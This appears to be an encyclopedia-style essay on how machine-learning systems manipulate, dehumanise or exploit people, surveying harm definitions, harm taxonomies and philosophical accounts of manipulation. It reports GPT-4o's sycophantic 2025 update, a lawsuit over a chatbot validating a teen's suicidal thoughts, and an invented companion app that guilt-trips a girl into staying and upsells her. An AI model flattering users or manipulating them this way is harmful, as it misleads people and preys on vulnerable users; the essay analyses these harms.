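# Psychological manipulation, dehumanisation and exploitation by machine-learning systems

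## Harm, risk and taxonomy: the terms

Psychological manipulation, dehumanisation and exploitation are three ways machine-learning systems may harm or wrong people. Roughly, manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's ability to make decisions based on reasons. Dehumanisation means depicting, treating or seeing people as less than fully human. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person agrees to the arrangement and gains from it. All three come up in connection with ordinary products such as social media feeds and chatbots, and with the paid data labelling that goes into them. It helps to define a few terms first, because arguments about such cases often stall when one side is talking about damage and the other about unfairness.

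### How a system learns and reaches the public

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes largely from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers choose an objective, a number a computer can calculate, such as how often people click, how long they stay or how highly they rate a reply. Training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal settings to improve that number. The developers then deploy the trained system, which means putting it into use with real people.

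The social network X has published the code for its "For You" feed, so the feed's objective is unusually easy to see. According to X (2026), a model uses what a user has liked, answered and shared to predict the probability of fifteen actions for each post the feed might show next. These include liking the post, replying, lingering on it, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the posts largely by that total. Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights.

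A hypothetical feed gives a like a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block minus 50, and scores each post by multiplying each weight by the chance of that reaction and adding the results. One post has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a block, so it scores 0.15. A more quarrelsome post has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.4% chance of a block. It scores 0.24 and ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and four times as many would block its author.

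No term in that sum measures whether readers were better off for having seen the post. Engagement serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, and there is some evidence that it is a poor one. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds that ranked posts by values they had picked themselves, and the resulting order was uncorrelated with the order in their engagement feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults also distinguished between content that draws engagement and content that an ideal feed would put first. These results show that a system can do well on its objective while departing from what its users say they want. They don't show that engagement ranking leaves anyone worse off, because people may describe a nobler feed than the one they would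 enjoy.

Chatbots go through a longer training process, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company starts with a base model trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the company updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

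In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. It validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the model had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

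### Harm and wrong

Whether that update harmed the people who liked it depends on what harm is. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, found that the overwhelming majority of articles on algorithmic harm never define the word. The few that do tend to borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined a harm as a setback to an interest, meaning anything in which a person has a stake, such as health, money, friendships or a measure of freedom. On this view, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Merely unpleasant experiences, which Feinberg called hurts and offences, count as harms only when they are bad enough to impede an interest.

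To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, which means violating what they are owed. This is different from harming them, but Diberardino and colleagues complain that even authors who cite Feinberg conflate the two by defining harm as a *wrongful* setback to interests.

An invented example shows the difference between wronging someone and harming them. A man with high blood pressure keeps skipping his tablets. The designers of his health app know that a fright will make him take them, so they have the app display readings ten points above the true ones. He takes the tablets and avoids a stroke. The designers have wronged him, because they deceived him about his own body and he has good reason to be angry when he finds out. But on the comparative test they seem not to have harmed him, because with honest readings he would have had the stroke.

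The man arguably also has an interest in knowing the truth about his own health, which the app set back. This objection is hard to resolve, because the more things count as interests, the fewer harmless wrongs there are, and Feinberg thought that few wrongs are entirely harmless. But even if this interest counts, the man is better off on balance, and his complaint against the designers does not depend on whether he is.

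Both kinds of case occur in real uses of algorithms. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of a system that justifiably selects an employee for redundancy, which may harm the employee badly without wronging them. A program that calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient also leads to bodily harm, usually without wronging the patient. Diberardino and colleagues also describe a job seeker whom a company's hiring algorithm rejects for belonging to a protected group. The applicant disliked the company anyway and happily takes a job elsewhere. The company has wronged the applicant but perhaps not harmed them.

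Diberardino and colleagues extend the point to a commercial program that a large hospital system used to assign extra care. The program treated the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was, which biased it against Black patients, who were both harmed and wronged. They hold that the program also wronged white patients, because those patients were part of an unjust system. That seems a stretch, since it is hard to see what anyone owed the white patients and failed to give them. The disagreement shows how much a claim of wrongdoing depends on a view about what people owe one another, which measuring outcomes cannot provide.

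A wrong gives the victim a claim against whoever committed it, whereas a harm does not automatically entitle the victim to a remedy from anyone. Diberardino and colleagues worry that speaking only of "harm" understates what companies and regulators owe. They advise designers to avoid wrongful harms first, then foreseeable systematic harms, and not to build a system that they can reasonably expect to wrong people.

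The comparative test can also miss obvious harms. In an example from Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes, but would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is no worse off than he would have been, so by this test he was not harmed, which is absurd. The problem matters for commercial technology because a company can always argue that a user who left its feed would have gone to a worse one. In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues that in most standard cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harm.

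In response to such problems, Ben Bradley has proposed dropping the notion of harm from ethical theory. Johansson and Risberg prefer a simpler definition, on which an event harms someone if it adversely affects their well-being. This gives the right answer in the Batman case, but they don't analyse "adversely affects" any further, so an investigator studying whether a chatbot has harmed its users can't tell from it what to measure. Using the comparative definition, the investigator can find similar people who did not use the chatbot and see how they fared. This definition remains the most useful one available for empirical questions, provided that the comparison is with leaving the person alone and not with what a worse company might have done.

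### Hazard and risk

Harm and wrong concern what has happened to someone. Engineers and regulators also need words for what might happen, and they take these from product safety. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The probability depends on people's exposure to the hazard, whether a dangerous event occurs, and the chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

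The blood-pressure app's false readings are a hazard because they may frighten a user into taking a double dose. The risk depends on how many people see false readings, how many of them would take extra tablets, how likely a pharmacist or a second device is to catch the mistake, and how ill an overdose would make them. The app was risky even though the man who avoided his stroke came to no harm.

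The terms are not fully settled. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses "hazard" for an *event* that could plausibly lead to harm, so a near miss counts as a hazard. More importantly, a definition of risk depends on the definition of harm it contains. ISO/IEC count only damage to health, property or the environment as harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, puts psychological harm under health and adds violations of human rights and breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act (*Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it) defines a "serious incident" to include infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, alongside death, serious damage to health and the disruption of critical infrastructure. In the terms used above, both documents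 count a kind of wrong as a harm.

The same article defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but none of its 68 definitions covers "harm". The definitions therefore leave open whether deceiving someone for their own good adds to a system's "risk". Under the narrower ISO/IEC definition of harm, it does not, unless the deception also endangers someone's health or property.

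### What a harm taxonomy is for

A harm taxonomy is an ordered list of kinds of harm. One use for it is record-keeping. If one country files an event under "fraud" and another files the same sort of event under "mental health", nobody can count them together. The OECD wants shared definitions largely so that events can be counted across countries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies such a taxonomy to 1,901 recorded AI incidents.

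Designers also use taxonomies as checklists before a launch. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, condensed 172 articles and frameworks into a list for practitioners who know little about harms. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests why such a checklist is useful. The company had discussed sycophancy internally for some time, but its launch tests did not cover it. In law, a list such as the one in the AI Act determines which events count as serious incidents.

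One way to build a taxonomy is to sort harms by cause. *Whose Risks Count?* classifies harms by whether they first arose in the system's own output, in people's dealings with the system, or in wider structures such as labour markets, and separately by whether they came from the provider's intended use or from misuse. Sorting by cause is useful to engineers, who need to know what to repair. But it often gives little help in anticipating who will be hurt, as Shelby and colleagues observe of lists built around system failures.

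Harms can also be sorted by type of damage, such as bodily, psychological or financial. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, sort 66 types of harm into eleven categories. They separately list who or what can suffer harm, from living individuals and marginalised groups to rivers and democratic norms. Listing victims can remind designers of people they would otherwise forget, such as workers who never appear on a product's screen. *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article, mentions other attributes that a taxonomy can include: severity, scale, reversibility and whether the harm can be quantified, which is often difficult for psychological harm.

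Shelby and colleagues also warn that any classification draws attention to some issues over others. Both the categories and the rules for applying them have this effect. *Whose Risks Count?*, for example, assigned each incident only to the first layer at which harm occurred. This counts each incident once but leaves out any harm at later layers.

### An invented case: the companion app

In a hypothetical case, a lonely girl of fifteen talks every evening to a companion chatbot, which a company sells as a friend. The company has trained it to lengthen conversations and increase sales. When she types that she is going to bed, the app replies that it will be sad without her and begs her to stay a little longer. If she stays, the app offers a paid upgrade that would let it remember more about her. Contractors in another country, who are paid low piece rates, later read the conversations and label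 them by mood and by whether the reply kept her talking. The company uses the labels to train the next version.

The pleading looks like manipulation, since it seems to work through guilt and gives her no reason to stay up. Selling upgrades at those moments looks like exploitation, because the company profits from her loneliness, and it may also be manipulative. The labelling seems to exploit the contractors, and possibly the girl too, since what she confides is used to make a product. The company may also be dehumanising them, by treating the girl as a source of minutes and payments and the contractors as a component of its software.

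It is not yet certain that any of these labels applies. The girl may enjoy the conversations and have nobody else to talk to, in which case she could be better off than she would be spending the evening without the app. The contractors may have taken the work because it pays better than anything else nearby. Either fact would count against a finding of harm but would not settle whether the company has wronged them. As for risk, ISO/IEC's guide describes a "vulnerable consumer" as someone in greater danger from a product because of age or mental condition, among other things, and a lonely fifteen-year-old seems to qualify.

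Under the rules of *Whose Risks Count?*, a coder who treated all this as a single incident would probably assign it to the layer for people's interactions with the system and classify it as intended use, since the app worked as its makers intended. The contractors' pay belongs to the labour and markets layer, but each incident gets only one layer, so the layer coding would omit it.

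## Where existing taxonomies put these harms, and whether they are neglected

*Whose Risks Count?* uses a rule that excludes the contractors' pay, and other taxonomies would classify the companion app differently. Their classification is relevant to a complaint several researchers made in 2026 that work on AI safety has concentrated on bias, false information and dangerous misuse, and neglected what ordinary products do to people's minds and relationships.

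### Four taxonomies

Many later lists build on a taxonomy of risks from language models that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021 and 2022. It has six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. None of the six headings refers to manipulation, dehumanisation or exploitation. Manipulation fits best under malicious uses or human-computer interaction, and the exploitation of workers under socioeconomic harms. Weidinger and colleagues later revised the areas. According to *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024), the new ones include "human autonomy and integrity harms", where manipulation fits better.

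Shelby and colleagues sort harms into five themes. Representational harms come from portrayals that demean or stereotype social groups. Allocative harms come from distributing money and opportunities unfairly, and quality-of-service harms come from systems that work worse for some groups than others. Interpersonal harms include damage to people's relationships, health, privacy and control over their lives. Societal harms affect politics, culture, the economy or the environment.

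Shelby and colleagues list "behavioral manipulation" as an interpersonal harm, under diminished health and well-being, and "labor exploitation" as a societal harm, next to technological unemployment. They have no separate entry for dehumanisation but discuss it under the demeaning of social groups, giving the example of image-tagging systems that confuse people with animals. Their method may partly explain the emphasis. They began by searching for phrases such as "allocative harm" and "representational harm", not for manipulation or exploitation, and they finished collecting papers in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release.

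A group of volunteers took a different approach and started from recorded events. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on a public archive of more than 1,500 incidents and issues, and wanted a list that the general public could use. They define nine types of harm and 69 specific harms, including an entry for each of the three harms discussed here:

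- **Coercion/manipulation**, a psychological harm, means covertly changing what users believe or do through nudging, "dark patterns" (interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make) or other opaque techniques.
- **Dehumanisation/objectification**, also a psychological harm, means depicting or treating people as not human, less than human, or objects.
- **Labour exploitation**, a societal and cultural harm, means using underpaid or offshore labour to develop, manage or optimise a system.

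Two of these entries have awkward boundaries. The psychological type as a whole covers impairment of mental health, but a company that treats people as objects can wrong them without impairing anyone's mental health, since they may never find out. The definition of labour exploitation leaves out customers, and it covers *offshore* labour as well as underpaid labour, so read literally it includes a well-paid engineer in another country.

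The largest collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository* how they extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. They first tried to sort these into Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, then revised the categories until nearly every risk fit. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The added domain covers failures of AI systems themselves, including systems that pursue goals of their own. A second scheme classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

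Manipulation appears in the descriptions of five subdomains in the MIT scheme: large-scale disinformation and influence; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; overreliance and unsafe use; AI systems that pursue their own goals; and AI systems with dangerous capabilities. In the first two, somebody misuses a system. The description of overreliance includes emotional dependence but mentions manipulation only as something "malicious actors" might do with a user's trust. The last two concern systems that act outside their makers' intentions or could cause mass harm. None of the five plainly describes a lawful business whose product manipulates customers as the business intended.

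Exploitation of people at work appears only in a subdomain about inequality and the quality of employment, whose description includes "exploitative dependencies between workers and their employers". No subdomain is about dehumanisation, though degrading portrayals of a group could go under misrepresentation or toxic content. Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, but nothing on the list would prompt a team to ask whether its product treats people as objects.

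### The companion app under each scheme

The table below gives the most likely place for each part of the case of the fifteen-year-old and her companion app.

| Taxonomy | Begging her to stay | Selling upgrades to her | Contractors' low pay | Treating her as minutes and payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Human-computer interaction | Human-computer interaction | Socioeconomic harms | No clear place |
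| Shelby and colleagues | Behavioural manipulation | Financial loss | Labour exploitation | Dignity loss |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Coercion/manipulation, or addiction | Financial loss | Labour exploitation | Dehumanisation/objectification |
| Slattery and colleagues | Overreliance and unsafe use | Overreliance, or targeted manipulation | Inequality and employment quality | No clear place |

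None of the four has an entry for taking unfair advantage of a user. A coder could record the girl's spending or her dependence on the app, but both are setbacks to her interests. If she values the upgrade and can afford it, there may be no setback to record, and the coder would have nowhere to put the complaint that the company profits from her loneliness.

Even the entries that seem to fit are debatable. Abercrombie and colleagues require that manipulation be covert, but the app begs her openly and hides only its reason. The MIT scheme puts "targeted manipulation" in the domain of malicious actors, so a coder would first have to decide that the company is one. The cause is unclear too. The company chose to reward long conversations, but the model may have learned to beg in training without anyone asking for it. Slattery and colleagues put 21% of the risks they coded in an "other" category,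 which covers risks that come from the interaction of humans and AI or whose source is unclear.

The number of labels a coder can use also matters. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators attach several harms to one incident, which would keep every part of the case. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, so a coder would first have to split the app into several risks. When Hutiri and colleagues studied 35 incidents involving synthetic speech, they found that existing categories did not show who suffered or who was responsible. They added a person's relation to the system, which records whether the person is its subject, interacts with it, suffers because of it without using it, or is excluded from it. A coder who asked those questions about the companion app would be more likely to notice the contractors, whom its users never see.

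### The case for neglect

A harm can be listed in a taxonomy and still get little attention. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework addressed 8 of their 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20, so a company relying on any one framework will probably miss some harms. This is weak evidence about whether the three harms here are neglected, because the subdomains were pooled from 74 documents and almost any single document would cover only some of them. The rarest topics they report are the welfare of AI systems, in 3% of frameworks, and risks from several AI systems interacting, in 7%.

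Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, looked at research output instead. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading machine learning and language technology conferences for words connected with different risks. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety in some form, and 10 concerned threats to cognition and mental health, or roughly one safety paper in 200. They found no papers on deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising because a machine does the work) and only two on addiction. They also searched the technical documents for seven families of commercial models, published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were a concern in these documents from the start, while deskilling and addiction received little attention.

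They offer five explanations, which they say rest heavily on their own perception:

- **Legal compliance.** Companies give priority to risks that regulations already cover.
- **Commercial incentives.** Accurate and inoffensive products win users' trust, but a company has no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use its product less.
- **Visibility.** A reviewer can often recognise violent or sexual material when it appears, whereas dependence may only show across many conversations.
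- **Ease of progress.** Researchers under pressure to publish prefer problems for which they can collect labelled examples and show improvement.
- **Industry influence.** Companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent, so academic researchers tend to follow their lead.

These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against one another, and they don't fit all the harms equally well. If the commercial explanation is right, a company will do more about strangers who use its system for fraud than about features that keep its own customers talking. OpenAI's launch tests missed the sycophancy in an update to GPT-4o, which fits the visibility explanation. The company soon withdrew the update, which fits the commercial explanation less well. Visibility doesn't explain the inattention to data workers' wages, which are easy to measure once someone asks for the figures.

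Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Affective AI Safety* that existing frameworks deal with emotional harms narrowly or not at all. They use the term for effects on a person's emotional life that set back their well-being, undermine their emotional autonomy or weaken their ability to manage their own feelings, whether or not the person notices. For example, someone used to a chatbot that is always patient and attentive may find it harder to put up with the friction of human relationships, even if no single reply contained anything wrong. As evidence that these harms are neglected, they cite a review of 144 open safety datasets, the vast majority of which concern content that is dangerous, toxic, biased or invasive of privacy.

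That review is good evidence about what developers can readily test for. But Ifländer and colleagues go too far when they write that current frameworks have no vocabulary for slow emotional harm. Abercrombie and colleagues list addiction, isolation and over-reliance, and the MIT scheme includes emotional dependence. Ways to detect these harms before release are mostly missing.

Studies of young people point to a similar gap between describing risks and addressing them. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18. They started from a taxonomy of young people's use of generative AI that already includes mental well-being and "misuse and exploitation". Some reported risks did not fit, so they added categories, including one for control, agency and power. For most risks, researchers had only proposed remedies. Few safeguards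 had been built and fewer evaluated, and the evaluations often measured technical performance rather than whether anyone was better protected.

Public complaints can show what experts leave out. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts on AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a taxonomy from the posts without starting from an existing one, then compared it with the MIT scheme. Their taxonomy covered 13 of the 24 MIT subdomains fully and 8 partly. It also included harms they did not find in the MIT scheme, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and pay disparities among gig workers managed by algorithms.

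The first of these arguably falls under emotional dependence, so the MIT scheme may lack the detail rather than the subject. The number of posts also doesn't measure how common a harm is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and when the researchers checked a sample of 50 posts that the model had accepted, they found that about three in ten did not describe an AI harm. Still, people were complaining about things for which the best-known expert list has no specific entry.

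### The case against neglect

The small number of papers that Chalkidis and Søgaard found depends on the words they searched for. Their published list includes "addiction", "dependence", "psychological" and "emotional", but no term for manipulation, persuasion or sycophancy. They would therefore have missed a paper on why chatbots flatter their users unless its title or abstract contained one of the listed words. They had too many papers to check by hand, and they present the results as a guide to trends, not as precise numbers.

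Chalkidis and Søgaard also counted only some conferences, leaving out CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction that published 71 of the 100 studies Saha and colleagues reviewed. Chalkidis and Søgaard did see a similar pattern at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which welcomes critical and human-centred work. So the neglect is probably real among the researchers who build and train models, but it is less clear for research as a whole.

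The MIT review is limited in a different way, because Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications and excluded documents about a single category of risk. A paper only about manipulation, or only about the treatment of data workers, could not have been among their 74 documents. Either subject could therefore look marginal in the review even if it had a large literature of its own.

Incident records also count against a blanket claim of neglect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used the MIT domains to compare three sources: the risks that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany published models; an earlier version of the MIT repository, which represents researchers' concerns; and the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports and held 869 incidents in January 2025. The figures for three of the domains are as follows.

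| MIT domain | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of all incidents, more than any other kind of misuse. Discrimination and toxicity accounted for more (27%), as did failures or limitations of the systems themselves (24%), but people who record incidents are clearly not overlooking manipulation by criminals. Rao and colleagues take the figures as evidence that experts pay it too little attention. This is convincing for developers, who rarely mention misuse of any kind, but much less so for researchers, whose 17% is not far below the 22% in the records.

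A typical case of this kind is a scam, such as one that used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. The companion app would more likely fall in the second row of the table, with 2% of incidents. That figure may be low because such harms are rare, or because they seldom become news. Rao and colleagues note that harms which develop slowly are harder to trace and less likely to reach the press. Their data also stop before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and before a lawsuit from August 2025 that Saha and colleagues describe. In that lawsuit, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts.

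### How neglected each harm is

Manipulation as a whole is not neglected. The MIT scheme has separate subdomains for fraud and propaganda. It puts manipulation by AI systems with their own goals under system safety and failures, a domain that more than three-quarters of the frameworks address. Manipulation by a legitimate product that works as intended gets less attention, especially from developers and at technical conferences. The public pays it more attention. Psychological distress and emotional harm was the third most common category in the Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues collected, at 14%, though that category also covers anxiety about AI in general.

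Coverage of dehumanisation depends largely on whether the problem is how a system portrays people or how it treats them. Researchers have studied degrading portrayals extensively under other names, such as hate speech, toxicity and stereotyping. Discrimination and toxicity together made up 44% of the risks in developers' model cards. Work on systems that treat people as objects is much harder to find, and of the four taxonomies, only Abercrombie and colleagues' has an explicit entry for it.

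Rowe and colleagues report that Reddit users described hiring tools such as one-way AI interviews, in which an applicant talks to software, as "dehumanising". The taxonomy places these complaints under bias in automated hiring, which suggests how such complaints get lost. Some of the applicants complained of bias, for instance because the software made no allowance for a disability. But an interview system that scored every group equally well could still leave applicants feeling that nobody had listened to them. Neither Chalkidis and Søgaard nor Rao and colleagues looked for dehumanisation by name, so it is unclear how much research exists on this form of it.

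Most of the taxonomies include exploitation of workers but give it little weight. Inequality and declining job quality together account for about 3% of the risks that researchers list, and at most 0.3% of those that developers mention. This may be partly because much data labelling happens before a system is released, and Slattery and colleagues placed only 13% of risks before deployment, against 62% after it. On Reddit, however, the largest group of posts in the category of algorithmic bias and unfairness came from gig workers, including delivery drivers and paid data labellers, who complained of unpredictable and deceptive pay.

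Of these harms, existing taxonomies develop the exploitation of users and of the people whose data a system uses the least. Shelby and colleagues list "exploitative or undesired inferences" as a violation of privacy, and Rowe and colleagues found enough anger about companies training models on personal data without consent to make it a category. Both entries concern what a company may know or collect, so they don't cover a company that has a lonely customer's permission to use what she tells it and does so to sell her more.

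## What makes an influence manipulative

Selling more to a lonely customer may be manipulation as well as exploitation, depending on how the company does it. An app that tells her what an upgrade does and what it costs uses rational persuasion, because it gives her reasons she can assess. An app that threatens to send her private messages to her classmates unless she pays uses coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines coercion as constraining someone's options until only one of them is rational. Coercion leaves her judgement intact, and she sees correctly that paying is the lesser evil.

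Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both of these. Manipulation overlaps with deception. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, so on their view the app manipulates her if it falsely tells her that the price will double tomorrow. People can also manipulate without lying, by playing on desires and emotions or by choosing which truths to mention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

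Nudges are harder to classify. A nudge changes the setting in which people choose, with the aim of steering them towards better choices without force, such as by putting the healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria. Defenders point out that something has to go at eye level, so the manager can't avoid influencing customers. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) uses a comparison to show that this doesn't make every such influence acceptable. Passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door.

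### Three rival accounts

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are not aware of it and could not easily discover it even if they tried to work out what was affecting them. The weaknesses include biases that most people share, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, and personal ones, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Susser and colleagues imagine a psychiatrist whose advertisements appear only to people who seem depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

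This account is popular in work on AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. The account also explains why people worry about data collection, since a company that knows its customers' weak points can exploit those weak points without the customers noticing.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes acting manipulatively as trying to lead someone astray by moving their beliefs, desires or emotions, which he calls "levers", away from certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what a person believes there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when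 it is Gretel's turn. He tells no lies, and Gretel already knows what he wants, but he is trying to make his wishes weigh more with her than they should.

The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer believes in. Noggle compares this with lying, which means saying what you believe to be false, whether or not it is. So the method alone never determines whether someone is manipulating. A campaigner who describes starving children to make people as sad as she thinks the children's suffering warrants is not manipulating anyone. The same is true of a sincere racist who stirs up fears he shares, although Noggle adds that he may be doing something worse.

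Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, drops the requirement of bad intentions. On this account, one person acts manipulatively towards another if two conditions hold:

1. The influencer aims to get the other person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. The influencer disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other person has to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that the word suggested lazy people, though many manipulators plan with great care, so Klenk now calls it indifference. By this test, a meditation app's notifications are manipulative if the designers would have sent them even if the notifications gave users no reason to meditate.

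Klenk objects that the hidden-influence account makes manipulation depend on the victim. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less alert customer. Klenk worries that governments would then teach the public to be vigilant instead of regulating salesmen. The objection is weaker than it looks, because Susser and colleagues distinguish attempting to manipulate from succeeding. They can say that the salesman tried and failed, and a regulator can prohibit attempts.

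### Four hard cases

The accounts give different verdicts on cases that resemble what chatbots and feeds do.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading astray (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open guilt trip | No, or a failed attempt | Only if the influencer thinks the guilt is undeserved | Yes, if guilt was simply what worked |
| A helpful default setting | Only if it works unnoticed | No, if the designer is sincere | Yes, if the designer chose it only because it works |
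| Flattery the user asked for | No | Only if the flatterer wants the user to believe something the flatterer thinks false | Yes, but perhaps harmless |
| A recommender that shifts tastes as a side effect | No, because nobody intended it | No, because nobody intended it | Not the shift itself |

Klenk borrows an example of a guilt trip from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He spends the weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He wants her to feel guilty and thinks she ought to. She cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account when deciding. But Janice may understand what her father is doing and still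 give in, so knowing about an influence is not always enough to resist it.

Mike is also a hard case for Noggle's account, because he is sincere. Klenk counts him as a manipulator, but this isn't obvious, since Janice's parents' fear is some reason for her to stay at home and Mike is telling her about it. On Klenk's test, it matters whether he would have said the same thing if it had given her no reason to stay. The companion app that begs a girl not to go to bed is easier to judge, because its makers rewarded long conversations whether or not she had any reason to stay. A definition based on covertness may not cover the app's pleading, though, because it pleads openly.

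Suppose an employer enrols its staff in a pension scheme by default but lets them opt out. Most stay in because leaving takes effort. Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or corrects one. This default both exploits inertia and corrects for it. A letter explaining the scheme would at least stop it from being hidden. On Klenk's account, a designer who cares about people's interests but picks a method only because it works is still manipulating them. Klenk accepts this result because he doesn't think manipulation is bad by definition.

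A nervous bridesmaid who asks a chatbot to flatter her about her speech knows what she is getting, so nothing is hidden. Carroll and colleagues hold that someone who is aware of an influence and meaningfully agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen classes soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but denies that manipulation is typically bad. Whichever label is right, the bridesmaid's request covers only her speech. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a pleasant reply, as GPT-4o's users did, hasn't asked for flattery and may take the reply for an honest opinion.

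Recommender systems are the hardest case for all three accounts. Suppose a video service's system learns to maximise viewing time and, over a year, narrows a viewer's tastes until they are easy to predict, though nobody planned this. Klenk's definition requires an aim, and the company's aim was to keep her watching. By that definition, the company may have manipulated her into watching, but not into changing her tastes.

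### Can software manipulate anyone?

The recommender suggests a more general argument:

1. Manipulating someone requires an intention, such as the intention to influence them covertly or to lead them astray.
2. Only something with a mind can have an intention.
3. Software has no mind.
4. Therefore, software cannot manipulate anyone.

A company can add that its engineers didn't intend the influence either. It then follows that nobody manipulated the viewer, however much her tastes have changed, so anyone who disagrees has to reject at least one of the premises. The usual replies dispute the first two premises or the company's addition, and don't claim that software has a mind.

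One reply, from Carroll and colleagues, defines intention by function: a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about minds or moral status. The definition is meant to distinguish a system that produces a manipulative message by chance from one that reliably uses such messages to get a result. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends interpreting "purposefully" in the Act's rule on manipulation the same way.

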